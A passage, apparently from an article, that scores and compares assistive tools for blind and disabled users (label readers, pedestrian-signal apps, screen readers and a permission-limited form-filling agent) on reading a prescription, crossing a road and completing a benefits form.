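| **Road:** limited assistant | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Benefits form:** screen reader | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
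| **Benefits form:** general agent | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Benefits form:** limited agent | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

To read the prescription, the limited assistant combines a general model with an OCR reader on the device. It has no access to the user's accounts. It reads out the exact line with the dose and warns the user if the two readings differ. This check gives it the highest score for detectable error, although both readers could miss the same faint decimal point. The OCR reader still works when the connection fails. The plain reader is easier to replace because free phone apps also read labels aloud, but its user may have to listen to the whole label to find one line.

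The plain reader scores 12 points in total and the limited assistant 11. If detectable error counts double, they tie at 14, and if it counts triple, the limited assistant wins by 17 to 16. Someone who takes a drug with a narrow safe dose has good reason to count it triple, but someone who only wants to tell two familiar boxes apart doesn't.

Crossing a road leaves much less time to notice an error. If an assistant takes three seconds to answer, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves about 42 metres between the photograph and the answer. One participant in the study by Seehorn and colleagues preferred OKO, an app that only reports what a pedestrian signal is showing, because tools based on general language models always gave him at least one false answer.

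The limited assistant for this task would describe the junction beforehand, then hand over to a signal reader and stay silent so the user can hear traffic. It would offer little beyond a separate app and be harder to replace, so the single-purpose app is the better choice. Neither can confirm that the road is clear, so the pedestrian still needs a cane or guide dog and the skill to judge traffic, and should treat the app as one more piece of evidence.

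A tool's range of abilities matters more for the benefits form. A screen reader lets a blind person enter and check every answer, but it cannot explain a confusing question, and it doesn't help someone who cannot operate a keyboard or switch. A general agent can do nearly all the work, but it may invent an answer, and a false statement on a benefits form can cost a person money or lead to an accusation of fraud. The agent also needs access to private documents, and moving its saved details to another agent could take a long time.

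The limited agent can open only the benefits website and the documents that its user chooses. It fills in a draft and names the document behind each answer, but it doesn't have permission to submit the form. The user checks the draft with their own screen reader or by reading the screen. If a form has 60 answers and each check takes ten seconds, checking adds ten minutes, which is reasonable for a form that may determine a year's income. A switch user would still avoid most of the typing and would have to press the submit button only once.
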